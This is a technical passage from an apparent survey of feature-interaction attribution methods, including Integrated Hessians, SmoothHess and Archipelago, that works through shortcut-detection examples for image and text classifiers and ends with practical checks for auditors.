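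### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

Janizek and colleagues keep the trained weights and replace every ReLU with SoftPlus while they compute the scores:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

The formula in their paper has $e^{-\beta z}$, which must be a misprint, because the minus sign makes the function fall as $z$ rises and approximate $\max(0, -z)$. Najafi and colleagues use the same replacement and give the correct sign.

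The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply SoftPlus bends. SoftPlus is always above ReLU, and the difference is largest at $z = 0$, where it is $(\log 2)/\beta$, or about 0.69 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.07 if $\beta$ is 10. The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump centred on zero. As $\beta$ grows, the bump gets taller and narrower, but its area remains 1.

The table shows what happens when SoftPlus replaces ReLU in the example, with exact integrals rather than sums over sample points.

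| | ReLU, unsmoothed | SoftPlus, $\beta = 1$ | SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | Limit of sharp smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the tag alone | 0 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Four-term difference | 1 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Each off-diagonal entry | 0 | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.173 |
| Each diagonal entry | 0.153 | 0.441 | 0.331 | 0.327 |
| Sum of all four entries | 0.307 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\beta = 1$, the scores describe a smoothed classifier that behaves differently from the original. The tag alone raises the horse logit by 0.38 in the smoothed classifier but has no effect in the original. Checking completeness does not reveal this difference, because the entries add up to the smoothed function's change in output, which is 1 for every $\beta$. An auditor can detect it by running both versions of the network on edited pictures, such as one with only the tag, and comparing the outputs.

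Janizek and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Dombrowski and colleagues that the replacement barely changes a trained network's outputs and single-feature scores. Increasing $\beta$ can make the approximation as accurate as desired, but if $\beta$ is very large, the bumps become so narrow that the sample points miss them again. With the 49-point sum from the previous section, the off-diagonal entry in the example is 0.309 when $\beta$ is 100, nearly twice the correct value, and almost zero when $\beta$ is 1,000. In both cases the entries no longer add up to 1, so checking completeness does reveal that 49 points are too few.

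For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points $k$:

$$k \le O\!\left(\frac{d\beta^2}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the error the user accepts. Doubling $\beta$ therefore quadruples the bound. The square comes from how fast the second derivative of SoftPlus can change, which is at most $\beta^2/(6\sqrt{3})$ per unit of $z$. The bound leaves out the size of the weights and the length of the path.

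They also tested deeper networks, with five and ten hidden layers of 50 units, on 100-feature inputs with $\beta$ from 1 to 20. The completeness error fell faster with smaller $\beta$, especially in the ten-layer network. These networks had random weights, so the experiment shows how smoothing affects the calculation but not how much it distorts a trained classifier.

Najafi and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may shift slightly during the analysis. They compute Hessians at many data points and average the absolute values for each pair of features. In a simulated credit dataset, their heatmap showed a strong interaction only between the two features designed to interact. That pair's interaction scores stayed low for the first 60 passes through the training data, while the influence of a simpler feature had already risen. Similarly, in the XOR task, the network learned the single-feature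 shortcut before the combination.

Smoothing every unit can also distort the pattern of interactions. *H-Sets* reports that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so it uses a different smoothing function.

### SmoothHess

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead of its individual units. They leave the network as it is and average its output over many slightly altered copies of the input:

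$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[f(x + \delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\delta$ is normally distributed noise, drawn independently for each feature, and $\sigma$ is its typical size. SmoothHess is the Hessian of $h$.

It matters that the averaging comes before the differentiation. SmoothGrad, an older method for single features, averages the slopes at noisy copies of the input. Doing the same with Hessians would average zeros. But the averaged output is a curved function, even if $f$ consists of flat pieces. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026), a paper about training, gives the simplest case:

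$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z + s), \qquad F''(s) = p(-s),$$

where $z$ is random and $p$ is its probability density. A small increase in $s$ makes some of the random values cross zero, and so the average slope rises. The second derivative is the density of values just about to cross.

A computer can average over only finitely many copies, and that average still consists of flat pieces. Differentiating it twice would give zero again. Torop and colleagues avoid this with a version of Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, which they extend to ReLU networks. It expresses the Hessian of $h$ using only first derivatives of $f$:

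$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\delta_i\,\frac{\partial f(x + \delta)}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

Suppose the outline's slope tends to be higher when the noise increases the tag's value and lower when the noise decreases it. The product on the right is then positive on average, and so is the interaction. If the noise in the tag doesn't affect the outline's slope, the product averages to zero.

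The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw many noise vectors $\delta$ and add each one to the input.
2. Compute the network's gradient, which is the list of all its slopes, at each noisy input.
3. Multiply every entry of $\delta$ by every entry of the gradient, which gives a table for each noisy input.
4. Average the tables, divide by $\sigma^2$, and average each entry with its mirror image so that the result is symmetric.

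The same gradients also yield the SmoothGrad scores with almost no extra computation. Torop and colleagues found that pairing each noise vector with its negative can make the estimate converge faster. Their method also allows different amounts of smoothing in different directions.

### Tests of SmoothHess

In the Four Quadrant test, Torop and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. The mixed second derivative is $K$ within each quadrant, so its average around the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at the origin for all but very small noise levels, where it reflected local irregularities in the network. The SoftPlus Hessian matched 2.5 for only a narrow range of the $\beta$ values tested, which ran from 0.1 to 10,000. Torop and colleagues attribute this to smoothing each unit separately, which does not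 give equal weight to points at equal distances from the input.

The target of 2.5 somewhat favours SmoothHess, because a symmetric average should give exactly that value. No quadrant has an interaction of 2.5, and one has an interaction of −10. If a classifier combined a tag and an outline in opposite ways on either side of an input, the average could hide the opposite effects.

The noise level $\sigma$ determines how large an area around the input SmoothHess covers. Torop and colleagues tested this with labels that had an interaction of 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. SmoothHess reflected both values as they changed $\sigma$, but the SoftPlus Hessian did not. Because the labels jumped at that boundary, the network could not reproduce them exactly, so they are only an approximate guide to the network's true interactions.

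For image classifiers, where nobody knows the true interactions, they tested how well the scores predict the network's behaviour near an input. They combined the SmoothGrad slopes and the SmoothHess second derivatives into a quadratic formula:

$$\tilde f(x + \Delta) = f(x) + G^{\mathsf T}\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}H\Delta,$$

where $G$ is the list of slopes, $H$ is the Hessian and $\Delta$ is the change in the input. They then measured the average squared error of this formula at random points within a fixed distance of the input. The test covered handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, with two network outputs and three distances for each.

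SmoothHess with SmoothGrad had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons, even though the researchers tried only three noise levels for it and more than 100 values of $\beta$ for SoftPlus. For the class logits, its error was 17% to 20% lower than the SoftPlus formula's on digits and 33% to 53% lower on colour photographs. It also had the lowest error at all three distances in ResNet101, a much larger network. Adding second derivatives usually reduced the error several-fold compared with SmoothGrad alone, so the interactions and curvature they measure describe the network's behaviour.

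The largest distance in this test was 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is the distance between two pictures that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing a whole tag from a photograph.

Torop and colleagues also used the scores to construct adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input meant to alter the prediction. They explained the class probability, which has nonzero second derivatives even without smoothing, so they could include the unsmoothed Hessian as a comparison. In 13 of 15 settings, attacks based on the unsmoothed Hessian and gradient worked less well than attacks using SmoothGrad alone, so nonzero second derivatives are not necessarily informative.

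A medical example is closer to an audit. A network learned to predict how much air a patient can breathe out in one second, using recordings that clinicians would normally discard because the patient had coughed. In one recording, the strongest interactions with the first half second were at the pauses caused by coughing. In another, without an early cough, the strongest interactions were weaker and occurred later. Coughing is known to affect this measurement, so its influence on the prediction seems legitimate. But a network could also use the cough as a shortcut if patients with poor lungs coughed more often.

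### What SmoothHess costs and leaves out

SmoothHess computes a score for every pair of features, so its time and memory grow with the square of the number of features. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, the table of scores would take up 91 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only the table's dominant patterns, but leave that to future work.

An auditor who already suspects a tag can avoid most of this computation, because the formula from Stein's lemma can be applied one row at a time. The row for a tag pixel needs only the noise in that pixel and the gradients, so the computation grows linearly with the number of features rather than quadratically. This does not help in a search for unknown shortcuts.

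SmoothHess is also local. It has no baseline, so its scores do not add up to a change in output, and an auditor cannot check them for completeness. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), the off-diagonal entry is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-1/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, because the noise almost never reaches the boundary. At (0.5, 0.5), which is on the boundary, the same noise gives 2.82. No choice of $\sigma$ raises the value at (1, 1) above 0.24, although the four-term difference is 1. A score near zero for a tagged horse therefore does not show that the classifier would respond the same way without the tag.

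In principle, an auditor could compute SmoothHess at many points between a baseline and the input and combine the results with the weights from Integrated Hessians. This would restore completeness for the smoothed network, but it would require repeating the whole SmoothHess calculation at every point.

### Networks with smooth activations

Many newer networks have no flat regions because they use activation functions that resemble ReLU but bend smoothly. These include GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests single-feature scores on both smooth and piecewise linear image networks. ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU, and ResNet101 is piecewise linear. The paper extends its theory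 to ReLU networks with Gaussian smoothing, which it calls the standard remedy.

GELU is already smooth, so an auditor can compute interactions on the network that made the prediction without replacing its activations. This is why Janizek and colleagues could apply Integrated Hessians directly to DistilBERT in the "not bad" example. If the example unit used GELU instead of ReLU, the four-term difference would be 0.68 and each off-diagonal entry would be about 0.16. These values differ from the ReLU unit's because the original unit computes a different function, not because the auditor changed it.

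People who train their own classifier can choose a smooth activation from the start. Janizek and colleagues used SoftPlus in their heart disease network, and Lerman and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU before training. This is less useful for auditing an existing ReLU classifier, because the auditor would have to train a new network, which might not learn the same shortcut.

Some networks, such as MobileNetV4, combine ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks, which compute how much weight to give different parts of the input. Their unsmoothed Hessians are generally not zero, so the scores can look plausible even though they leave out all the curvature at the ReLU boundaries. Comparing each row with its Integrated Gradients score is particularly useful for these networks.

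The Hessian at a single input can be unreliable even with smooth activations. Take $\mathrm{GELU}(2(x_1 + x_2 - 1))$, the same kind of unit with weights twice as large. The four-term difference is +1.91, but the mixed second derivative at (1, 1) is −0.43, because GELU curves downwards once $z$ exceeds about 1.41. An auditor who used only the Hessian at that input would conclude that the tag and the outline were redundant. Integrated Hessians gives each off-diagonal entry about +0.40, because it includes the upward bend in the middle of the path. Large weights can also make that bend almost as sharp as ReLU's, so the sum again needs many sample points to capture it.

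## Saturation, noisy gradients and baselines

A smooth network can also have second derivatives close to zero when it is saturated, meaning that its output hardly changes when the inputs change, even though the features matter. The slopes in a saturated region are small too, whereas they can be steep in the linear regions of a ReLU network. Switching to smooth activation functions doesn't help, because the network is already smooth.

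### Why the Hessian at the input can miss a decisive shortcut

Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, which makes the feature look unimportant. Integrated Gradients includes the steep part near the baseline, so it attributes the full 0.993 to the feature.

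The same can happen to an interaction. Suppose a horse classifier computes

$$f(s, c) = 1 - e^{-5sc},$$

where $s$ is the photographer's tag and $c$ the outline of a horse. The output is 0.993 with both and 0 with either one alone, so removing the tag from a tagged horse wipes out the whole score. But the mixed second derivative is $(5 - 25sc)\,e^{-5sc}$, which at (1, 1) is only −0.13. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the tag and the outline hardly interact, or that they are slightly redundant.

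Integrated Hessians gives each off-diagonal entry 0.248, which is a quarter of the four-term difference, the same fraction it gives for a plain product. The integral includes the first 45% of the line from the baseline to the input, where the second derivative is positive, starting from 5 at the baseline.

*H-Sets* deals with saturation by using the Hessian at the input only to find interacting pairs. It then scores groups of pixels by integrating first derivatives along the straight line. However, saturation can still hide a pair at the first stage, because the method keeps a pair only if its second derivative exceeds a threshold, which was 0.5 in the main tests. In this example, it would discard the pair formed by the tag and the outline.

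### Logit or probability

Converting a logit to a probability itself causes saturation, because a probability cannot exceed 1. For example, a two-class classifier might have a horse logit of −2 with neither cue, rising by 4 for each cue present.

| | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | −2 | 0.119 |
| Tag only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Outline only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both cues | 6 | 0.9975 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.645 |

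The classifier adds up the evidence from the cues, but the first cue already brings the probability close to 1, so the second can raise it only slightly. Integrated Hessians therefore gives off-diagonal entries of about −0.10 each when an auditor explains the probability, and exactly zero when the auditor explains the logit.

The auditor should normally explain the logit, because probabilities can make very different classifiers look alike. In a second classifier, either cue alone raises the logit to 2, and so do both together. Its interaction is −4 in the logit and −0.762 in the probability, which is close to the first classifier's probability interaction. But if a picture contains both cues and evidence against "horse" that lowers the logit by 5, the first classifier still gives "horse" a probability of 0.73, while the second gives it 0.05.

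With more than two classes, even the logit of one class can mislead, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a network added $sc$ to every logit, each logit would have an interaction of 1 between the tag and the outline, but this interaction would not affect any answer. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as horse minus car, removes this ambiguity.

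The probability is the right output to use if the question is about the probability itself, such as whether deleting a cue would noticeably change a risk that a doctor reads off a screen. An interaction of −0.645 is then correct, because the second cue adds little. Either way, the auditor has to say which output the scores refer to. Sarpong and Commey include this in the first item of their checklist for studies that use attributions.

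### Saturation that the model has learned

Using the logit does not remove every kind of saturation. For example, the negative adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" had positive interactions with each other. Janizek and colleagues found that adding "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" to "a bad movie" raised DistilBERT's confidence that the review was negative only from 0.9981 to 0.9984.

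Converting these probabilities back to log-odds, which are the logit in a two-class model, removes the saturation that came from turning logits into probabilities. The log-odds still rise only from 6.26 to about 6.44. In a classifier that added up evidence from each word, three strongly negative adjectives would have raised them far more. DistilBERT itself therefore gives little weight to repeated criticism, and the adjectives are redundant whether the auditor explains the probability or the logit.

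This is reasonable behaviour for a review classifier, but it can hide a shortcut. If a review already contains several harsh words, a rating such as "3 out of 10" can hardly change the logit, so its main effect and interactions in that review are small. The same rating might decide the label of a lukewarm review. An auditor should also test a suspected cue on inputs that are hard to classify, where the logit can still change.

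### Noise along the path

Integrating along a path avoids relying on a saturated endpoint, but it makes the scores depend on the network's behaviour at every point on the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) studied the resulting noise in single-feature scores. For one photograph, the prediction hardly changed over the last 70% of the straight path from a black image to the photograph, so this stretch should have contributed almost nothing to the scores, but individual pixels still had large gradients there.

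Some of these slopes were positive and others negative, so they cancelled in the total but still contributed to each pixel's own score. The slopes at different points along the line tended to be similar, so they did not average out as random variation would have, and irrelevant pixels accumulated nonzero scores.

In deep networks, slopes can also change so quickly between nearby inputs that they resemble white noise. Sarpong and Commey call this gradient shattering and note that it gets worse with depth. A sum over a few points may then depend heavily on where those points fall.

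Second derivatives magnify small irregularities much more than slopes do. Take the classifier that needs both the tag and the outline, and add a tiny ripple to its output:

$$f(s, c) = sc + 0.001\,\big[1 - \cos\big(100(s - c)\big)\big].$$

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.002. It is zero wherever $s = c$, including the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But it lowers the mixed second derivative by 10 at every point on that line.

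| | Without the ripple | With the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (tag, outline) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Each diagonal entry of Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Each off-diagonal entry | 0.25 | −2.25 |
| Sum of all four entries | 1 | 1 |
| Four-term difference | 1 | 1.00 |

An auditor would conclude from the second column's off-diagonal entries that the tag and the outline are strongly redundant, even though the classifier needs both. Checking completeness does not reveal the problem, because the entries still add up to the change in output and each row adds up to the feature's Integrated Gradients score. Sampling more points doesn't help either, because the second derivative is −9 along the entire line.

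The line also passes through inputs unlike any real data. With a black baseline, for example, it includes the photograph at 20% brightness, and most classifiers are not trained on such images. Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain the slopes at these inputs. This affects Integrated Hessians more than Integrated Gradients, which weights all points on the line equally, because the weight $-t\ln t$ in Integrated Hessians puts about 60% of the total on the half nearer the baseline.

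### Choosing a different path

Kapishnikov and colleagues respond to the noise by changing the path. At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients computes the slope of every pixel that has not yet reached its final value, then moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes towards the input. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe this rule as following the steepest slopes.

The scores still add up to the change in output. But each step depends on the previous one, so software can't process the points for a single picture in parallel. The path can also stray far from the straight line, so users can force it to return to it at chosen points, called anchors. Kapishnikov and colleagues report that the method did better than related methods in nearly every experiment.

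The new path can hide a shortcut that acts only through an interaction. Suppose the classifier computes $sc + 0.1c$ for tag $s$ and outline $c$, and the path changes one feature at a time. At the baseline, the tag's slope is 0 and the outline's is 0.1, so the path changes the tag first. The tag's slope stays at 0 because the outline is still absent. The path then changes the outline, which gets the entire score of 1.1, although the output would be only 0.1 without the tag. The straight line gives the tag 0.5 and the outline 0.6. With one anchor halfway, Guided Integrated Gradients gives them 0.25 and 0.85.

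Other methods change the path for different reasons:

- Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred picture and gradually sharpens it, instead of fading it in from black.
- IG² follows steep slopes in order to avoid saturated regions, as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. This is nearly the opposite of Guided Integrated Gradients, which avoids steep slopes because they bring noise.
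- Integrated Decision Gradients, from 2024, also targets saturation. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), it emphasises the part of the path where the output changes fastest.
- Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the points on the path similar to real data. Denoising Diffusion Path does this with a diffusion model, a kind of generative model that produces images by removing noise.
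- Geodesic Integrated Gradients takes the shortest path under a measure of distance that depends on the network's slopes, as *FRInGe* (2026) describes.

A method that relies on a generative model also needs evidence that this second model is accurate.

These methods all score single features, and extending them to pairs requires more than replacing the straight line in the Integrated Hessians formula. That formula is derived from how one feature's score changes when another feature changes. If the path depends on the input, changing the second feature also moves the path, which adds terms to the formula. In Guided Integrated Gradients, the path can jump when two pixels swap places in the ranking of slopes, and then the derivative does not exist.

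Smoothing the network is a simpler way to reduce noise in Integrated Hessians. Janizek and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with SoftPlus made the gradients point in more similar directions along the line from the baseline to the input.

### Features that match the baseline

The Integrated Hessians score for a pair of features contains the factor $(x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)$. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, this factor is zero for every pair that includes it. A black mark on a photograph therefore gets no main effect and no interactions when the baseline is a black image, however much the classifier relies on the mark.

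For example, let $b$ be the brightness of the mark's pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose the classifier computes $(1 - b)c$. It classifies a picture as a horse only if the picture contains both a black mark and the outline. At the input, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, so the output is 1. With a black baseline, $b$ is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the outline gets the whole score and the auditor would see no sign of a shortcut. If the mark's pixels are white in the baseline, each off-diagonal entry is 0.25 and the four-term difference is 1.

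Shapley-style indices with a fixed baseline have the same limitation. If the baseline is black, switching a black mark "off" replaces black with black, and a white baseline hides white marks in the same way. A blurred baseline removes fine print but can leave a large, even patch almost unchanged. With a padding-token baseline, the padding at the end of a short review gets a score of zero, even if the classifier uses the amount of padding as a sign that the review is negative.

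The baseline also affects the scores of features that differ from it. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing from a zero baseline to an average baseline could reverse the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input. They argue that this becomes a problem only when someone presents the scores without naming the baseline, or as if no other baseline were possible.

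Averaging over many baselines reduces the chance of missing a cue, because a black mark, for example, differs from at least some of them. But averaging can dilute an interaction, as it did with the tag earlier, or cancel scores of opposite sign, so keeping the score for each baseline is useful.

Computation time grows with the number of baselines. With 50 points per line, 20 baselines require second derivatives at 1,000 points instead of 50. Expected Hessians saves time by drawing a new baseline for each sample point instead of integrating fully from every baseline, but its scores then contain random error. Janizek and colleagues used 200 samples for their heart disease network and thought this was probably more than they needed. That network had only 13 input features, so the number is a weak guide to how many samples a photograph needs.

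### Explanations that change while outputs stay the same

The ripple in the earlier example could occur by accident, but someone could also add one deliberately to disguise a shortcut. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that explanations can also be manipulated by changing the input. Sarpong and Commey summarise this work and a similar attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. For typical inputs, the attackers found tiny changes to the picture that barely affected the prediction but substantially changed the heatmap. The attacks worked on several methods that rely on slopes, including plain slopes and slopes multiplied by the input.

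Flat ReLU regions help explain why this is possible, because an attacker can look for a nearby region with nearly the same output but very different slopes. A given trained network has a finite number of regions and so a finite number of possible slopes, which limits how much the slopes can change. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the change in the heatmap can be made arbitrarily large therefore can't be true of the slopes.

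These attacks targeted single-feature scores. The ripple example shows that pair scores can be even more fragile, because the ripple reverses the sign of the interaction but leaves Integrated Gradients unchanged.

One response is to smooth the network, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with SoftPlus, or to smooth its attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend limiting how quickly the scores can change with the input, which can be done approximately by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. They also cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing makes scores more stable and, under certain conditions, no worse at predicting how the output responds to changes in the input.

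Smoothing averages out the ripple if the noise is large enough. At any point on the straight line, SmoothHess gives an interaction of −2.7 when the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.01. When $\sigma$ is 0.05, the interaction is 1.0, as it would be without the ripple.

Smoothing does not protect against every form of concealment. Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated on real data but appeared fair when explained with LIME and KernelSHAP, which test a model on many edited versions of an input. This worked because edited inputs often look unlike real ones, so a model can treat them differently. Someone who controls the training could use the same method to deceive an auditor who cuts tags out of photographs, unless the edited pictures look realistic.

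### Checks that a user can run

Four checks cover most of these problems. Each can miss something that another detects.

1. **Measure the completeness gap.** Check the total of the Integrated Hessians scores against the change in output, and each row against its Integrated Gradients score. If more sample points don't close a gap, suspect missing curvature at ReLU boundaries. A small gap does not rule out a ripple or an unsuitable baseline.

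2. **Vary the smoothing.** Repeat the calculation with several values of SoftPlus's $\beta$, or of $\sigma$ for SmoothHess, and look for pairs whose sign or rank changes. A change may come from a ripple, or from an interaction that really differs between the input and points further away. Also compare the smoothed network's outputs with the original's on a few edited pictures.

3. **Use several baselines.** For photographs, these should include a dark one, a light one and one that replaces only the suspected cue with plausible surroundings. If a pair scores zero with one baseline and strongly with another, check whether one of its features matches the first baseline.

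4. **Compare with the four-term difference.** Compute it for the highest-scoring pairs, using the same logit and baseline as before. This takes at most 80 outputs for 20 pairs. The signs and the ranking should roughly agree, but the sizes need not. It is worth doing this once with the rest of the picture present and once with it at the baseline, in case the other evidence has already saturated the logit.

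The four-term difference is the most robust of these checks against small irregularities. A ripple that changes every output by at most 0.002 changes the four-term difference by at most 0.008, however sharply the ripple bends. If Integrated Hessians and the four-term difference disagree about a tag, and the edited pictures look realistic, the four-term difference is the better guide to what happens when the tag is removed.

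## From pairs of pixels to regions

The four-term difference works well for a few suspected pairs, but a search for unknown shortcuts has to cover the whole picture. Testing all 11.3 billion pairs of input numbers in a 224 by 224 colour photograph against one baseline takes about one model call per pair, so a classifier that processes 1,000 pictures a second would need 131 days. Most of the results would also mean little, because a tag covers hundreds of pixels and changing two of them hardly affects the output.

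An auditor can reduce this computation by computing only a few rows of the Hessian, grouping pixels into larger features, or estimating the scores from a limited number of model calls. Many methods combine these approaches.

### Single rows and larger features

A row of the Hessian holds one pixel's second derivatives with every other pixel. Software can compute it by taking the slope for that pixel and differentiating it once more, which costs only a few times as much as an ordinary gradient. The full table would take one such pass for each of the photograph's 150,528 input numbers. For a suspected tag, the auditor can combine the rows of all its pixels in a single pass:

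$$Hd = \nabla\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot d\big).$$

Here $d$ holds the difference between input and baseline at each tag pixel and zero elsewhere. The result has one number per pixel, which measures how that pixel interacts with the tag as a whole. As with single rows of SmoothHess, this works best when the auditor already suspects a particular shortcut.

Grouping pixels reduces the number of features. Dividing the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 features and 19,110 pairs, while dividing it into 50 irregular segments gives only 1,225 pairs. The drawback is that interactions between pixels in the same group become part of the group's main effect.

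Another way to group pixels is to use the classifier's own layers. In *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues compute second derivatives with respect to pairs of positions in a network's feature map, an intermediate layer where each position describes a region of the image. A typical final map has 7 by 7 positions, so there are 1,176 pairs. Their method, Taylor-CAM, measures how much changing one region would alter the importance of another. In their example, an automated driver must stop at a yield sign only if a car is passing. The method squares its scores, so it can't distinguish redundant regions from regions that the network needs together.

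### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which finds groups of interacting features and then scores each group. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works on ReLU networks without smoothing. For photographs, the features are segments of similar colour, and the baseline is a black image.

The detection step, ArchDetect, computes the four-term difference for each pair of segments twice, once with the rest of the picture present and once with the rest at the baseline. It squares both values and averages them:

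$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\left(I_{ij,\ \text{rest on}}^2 + I_{ij,\ \text{rest off}}^2\right).$$

Most of the outputs serve several pairs, so 50 segments take 2,552 model calls.

The two contexts matter when a third feature affects the interaction. In the earlier classifier that needs a tag, a hurdle and an outline, the tag and the outline interact only when the hurdle is on, so ArchDetect gives them a score of 0.5. In the classifier where any two of the three suffice, the pair's interactions are +1 and −1, which cancel in the Shapley interaction index. ArchDetect squares them before averaging, so it gives the pair a score of 1.

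ArchDetect can still miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other features are on and others are off. Tsang and colleagues consider this unlikely for groups of more than three features, because a baseline value such as a blank token carries no meaning. In their tests on four formulas with 40 features, ArchDetect ranked the interacting pairs perfectly. On the last three formulas, the other methods they could run scored at most 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. However, they had chosen formulas whose interactions appear in the two contexts that ArchDetect checks. In a more informative test on real classifiers, they added a third, random context, and the top pairs changed little for both BERT and the image network ResNet152.

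Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs. If the tag interacts with the outline and the outline with the hurdle, all three form one group. The scoring step, ArchAttribute, gives each group the change in output when that group alone is switched on:

$$\phi(G) = f(\text{only } G \text{ on}) - f(\text{all off}).$$

Janizek and colleagues object that Archipelago's score measures a group's total contribution, not the interaction among its features. They show that the score is equivalent to a Shapley value that treats each group as a single player. This makes sense because Archipelago forms the groups so that no interactions remain between them, and the order in which they are switched on therefore makes no difference.

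The four horse classifiers illustrate the objection. The tag-only classifier and the weighted sum have no interaction, so Archipelago scores the tag and the outline separately. Of the other two classifiers, the interaction is −1 in one and +1 in the other. ArchDetect squares these values and groups the two features in both cases, and ArchAttribute gives each group a score of 1. The auditor therefore can't tell whether either cue is enough on its own or the classifier needs both. The effect of the tag alone would settle this, and ArchDetect has already computed the output needed to measure it.

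Tsang and colleagues argue that people want to know the total. In the earlier example of "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", "bad" and "awful" interact positively, but together they make the review more negative. ArchAttribute gives the pair a negative score, as most readers would expect. The total also suits an auditor who wants to know how far a region by itself could push the classifier towards "horse".

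One reviewer asked why subtracting the baseline output should make the scores more interpretable (NeurIPS, 2020). Tsang and colleagues' evidence is that the scores agree with human labels. Among each method's most extreme scores, the correlation with the labelled sentiment of phrases was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. But those labels describe the sentiment of a whole phrase, so they favour a method that measures a phrase's total effect.

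The image test is a poor measure of how well a method finds shortcuts. It checked whether high attribution scores fell on segments that belong to an object of the predicted class, and ArchAttribute reached 0.919 out of 1. If a classifier recognised horses by the hurdles, a method that correctly highlighted the hurdles would do worse on this test.

In practice, Tsang and colleagues merge only the few strongest pairs, so interactions between groups can remain. Suppose Archipelago merges only the tag and the outline in the classifier that needs all three features. The group and the hurdle then both get a score of 0 although the output rises by 1, an error that shows up as a completeness gap.

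The opposite approach is to remove the group and measure how far the output falls, which *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) calls group ablation. If either cue is enough, the tag scores 1 when it is the only feature kept and 0 when it is the only one removed. If the classifier needs both cues, the tag scores 0 when kept alone and 1 when removed alone. Using both methods therefore separates the cases that Archipelago does not distinguish.

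Tsang and colleagues also applied Archipelago to a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The method often highlighted the large blood vessels near the heart, mostly as interactions. The vessels might look different because of the disease, or because of how a hospital positioned its patients.

### Estimating interactions from few model calls

Archipelago limits computation by checking only two contexts. The Shapley interaction index averages over all contexts, so researchers have to estimate it. Thies and colleagues compare several approaches.

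The simplest method is to switch features on in random orders and average the interactions along the way, but each output is then used to estimate the scores of only a few pairs. SHAP-IQ, from 2023, uses every output to estimate every score, weighting each output by how likely its subset of features was to be drawn. This is fast, but the variance of the estimates grows with the square of the outputs' magnitude.

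KernelSHAP-IQ, from 2024, fits a formula with a term for each feature and each pair of features. It is more accurate but needs many model calls. With 196 squares, the formula has 19,306 terms, and determining them all requires at least that many model outputs.

Sparse recovery assumes that most terms are zero. If only a few features and small groups matter, a limited number of model outputs can be enough to find them. SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, look for a small number of Fourier terms. These are the terms of a formula in which each feature is +1 or −1, such as $-x_1x_2$ in the XOR task. These methods suit a shortcut made of a few words or segments better than one spread across the picture.

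ProxySPEX first trains a set of decision trees to predict the classifier's output from which features are on, then converts the trees to coefficients. This conversion becomes exponentially slower as the trees get deeper, so ProxySPEX has to discard many of them.

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues presented ProxySHAP, which computes the interactions directly from the trees. Each leaf of a decision tree applies when certain features are on and certain others are off. For example, a leaf might add 1 to the output if the tag is on and the hurdle is off. The leaf's contribution is $s(1-h) = s - sh$, so its dividends are 1 for the tag and −1 for the pair. ProxySHAP adds up the dividends from every leaf to get the exact interactions of the trees.

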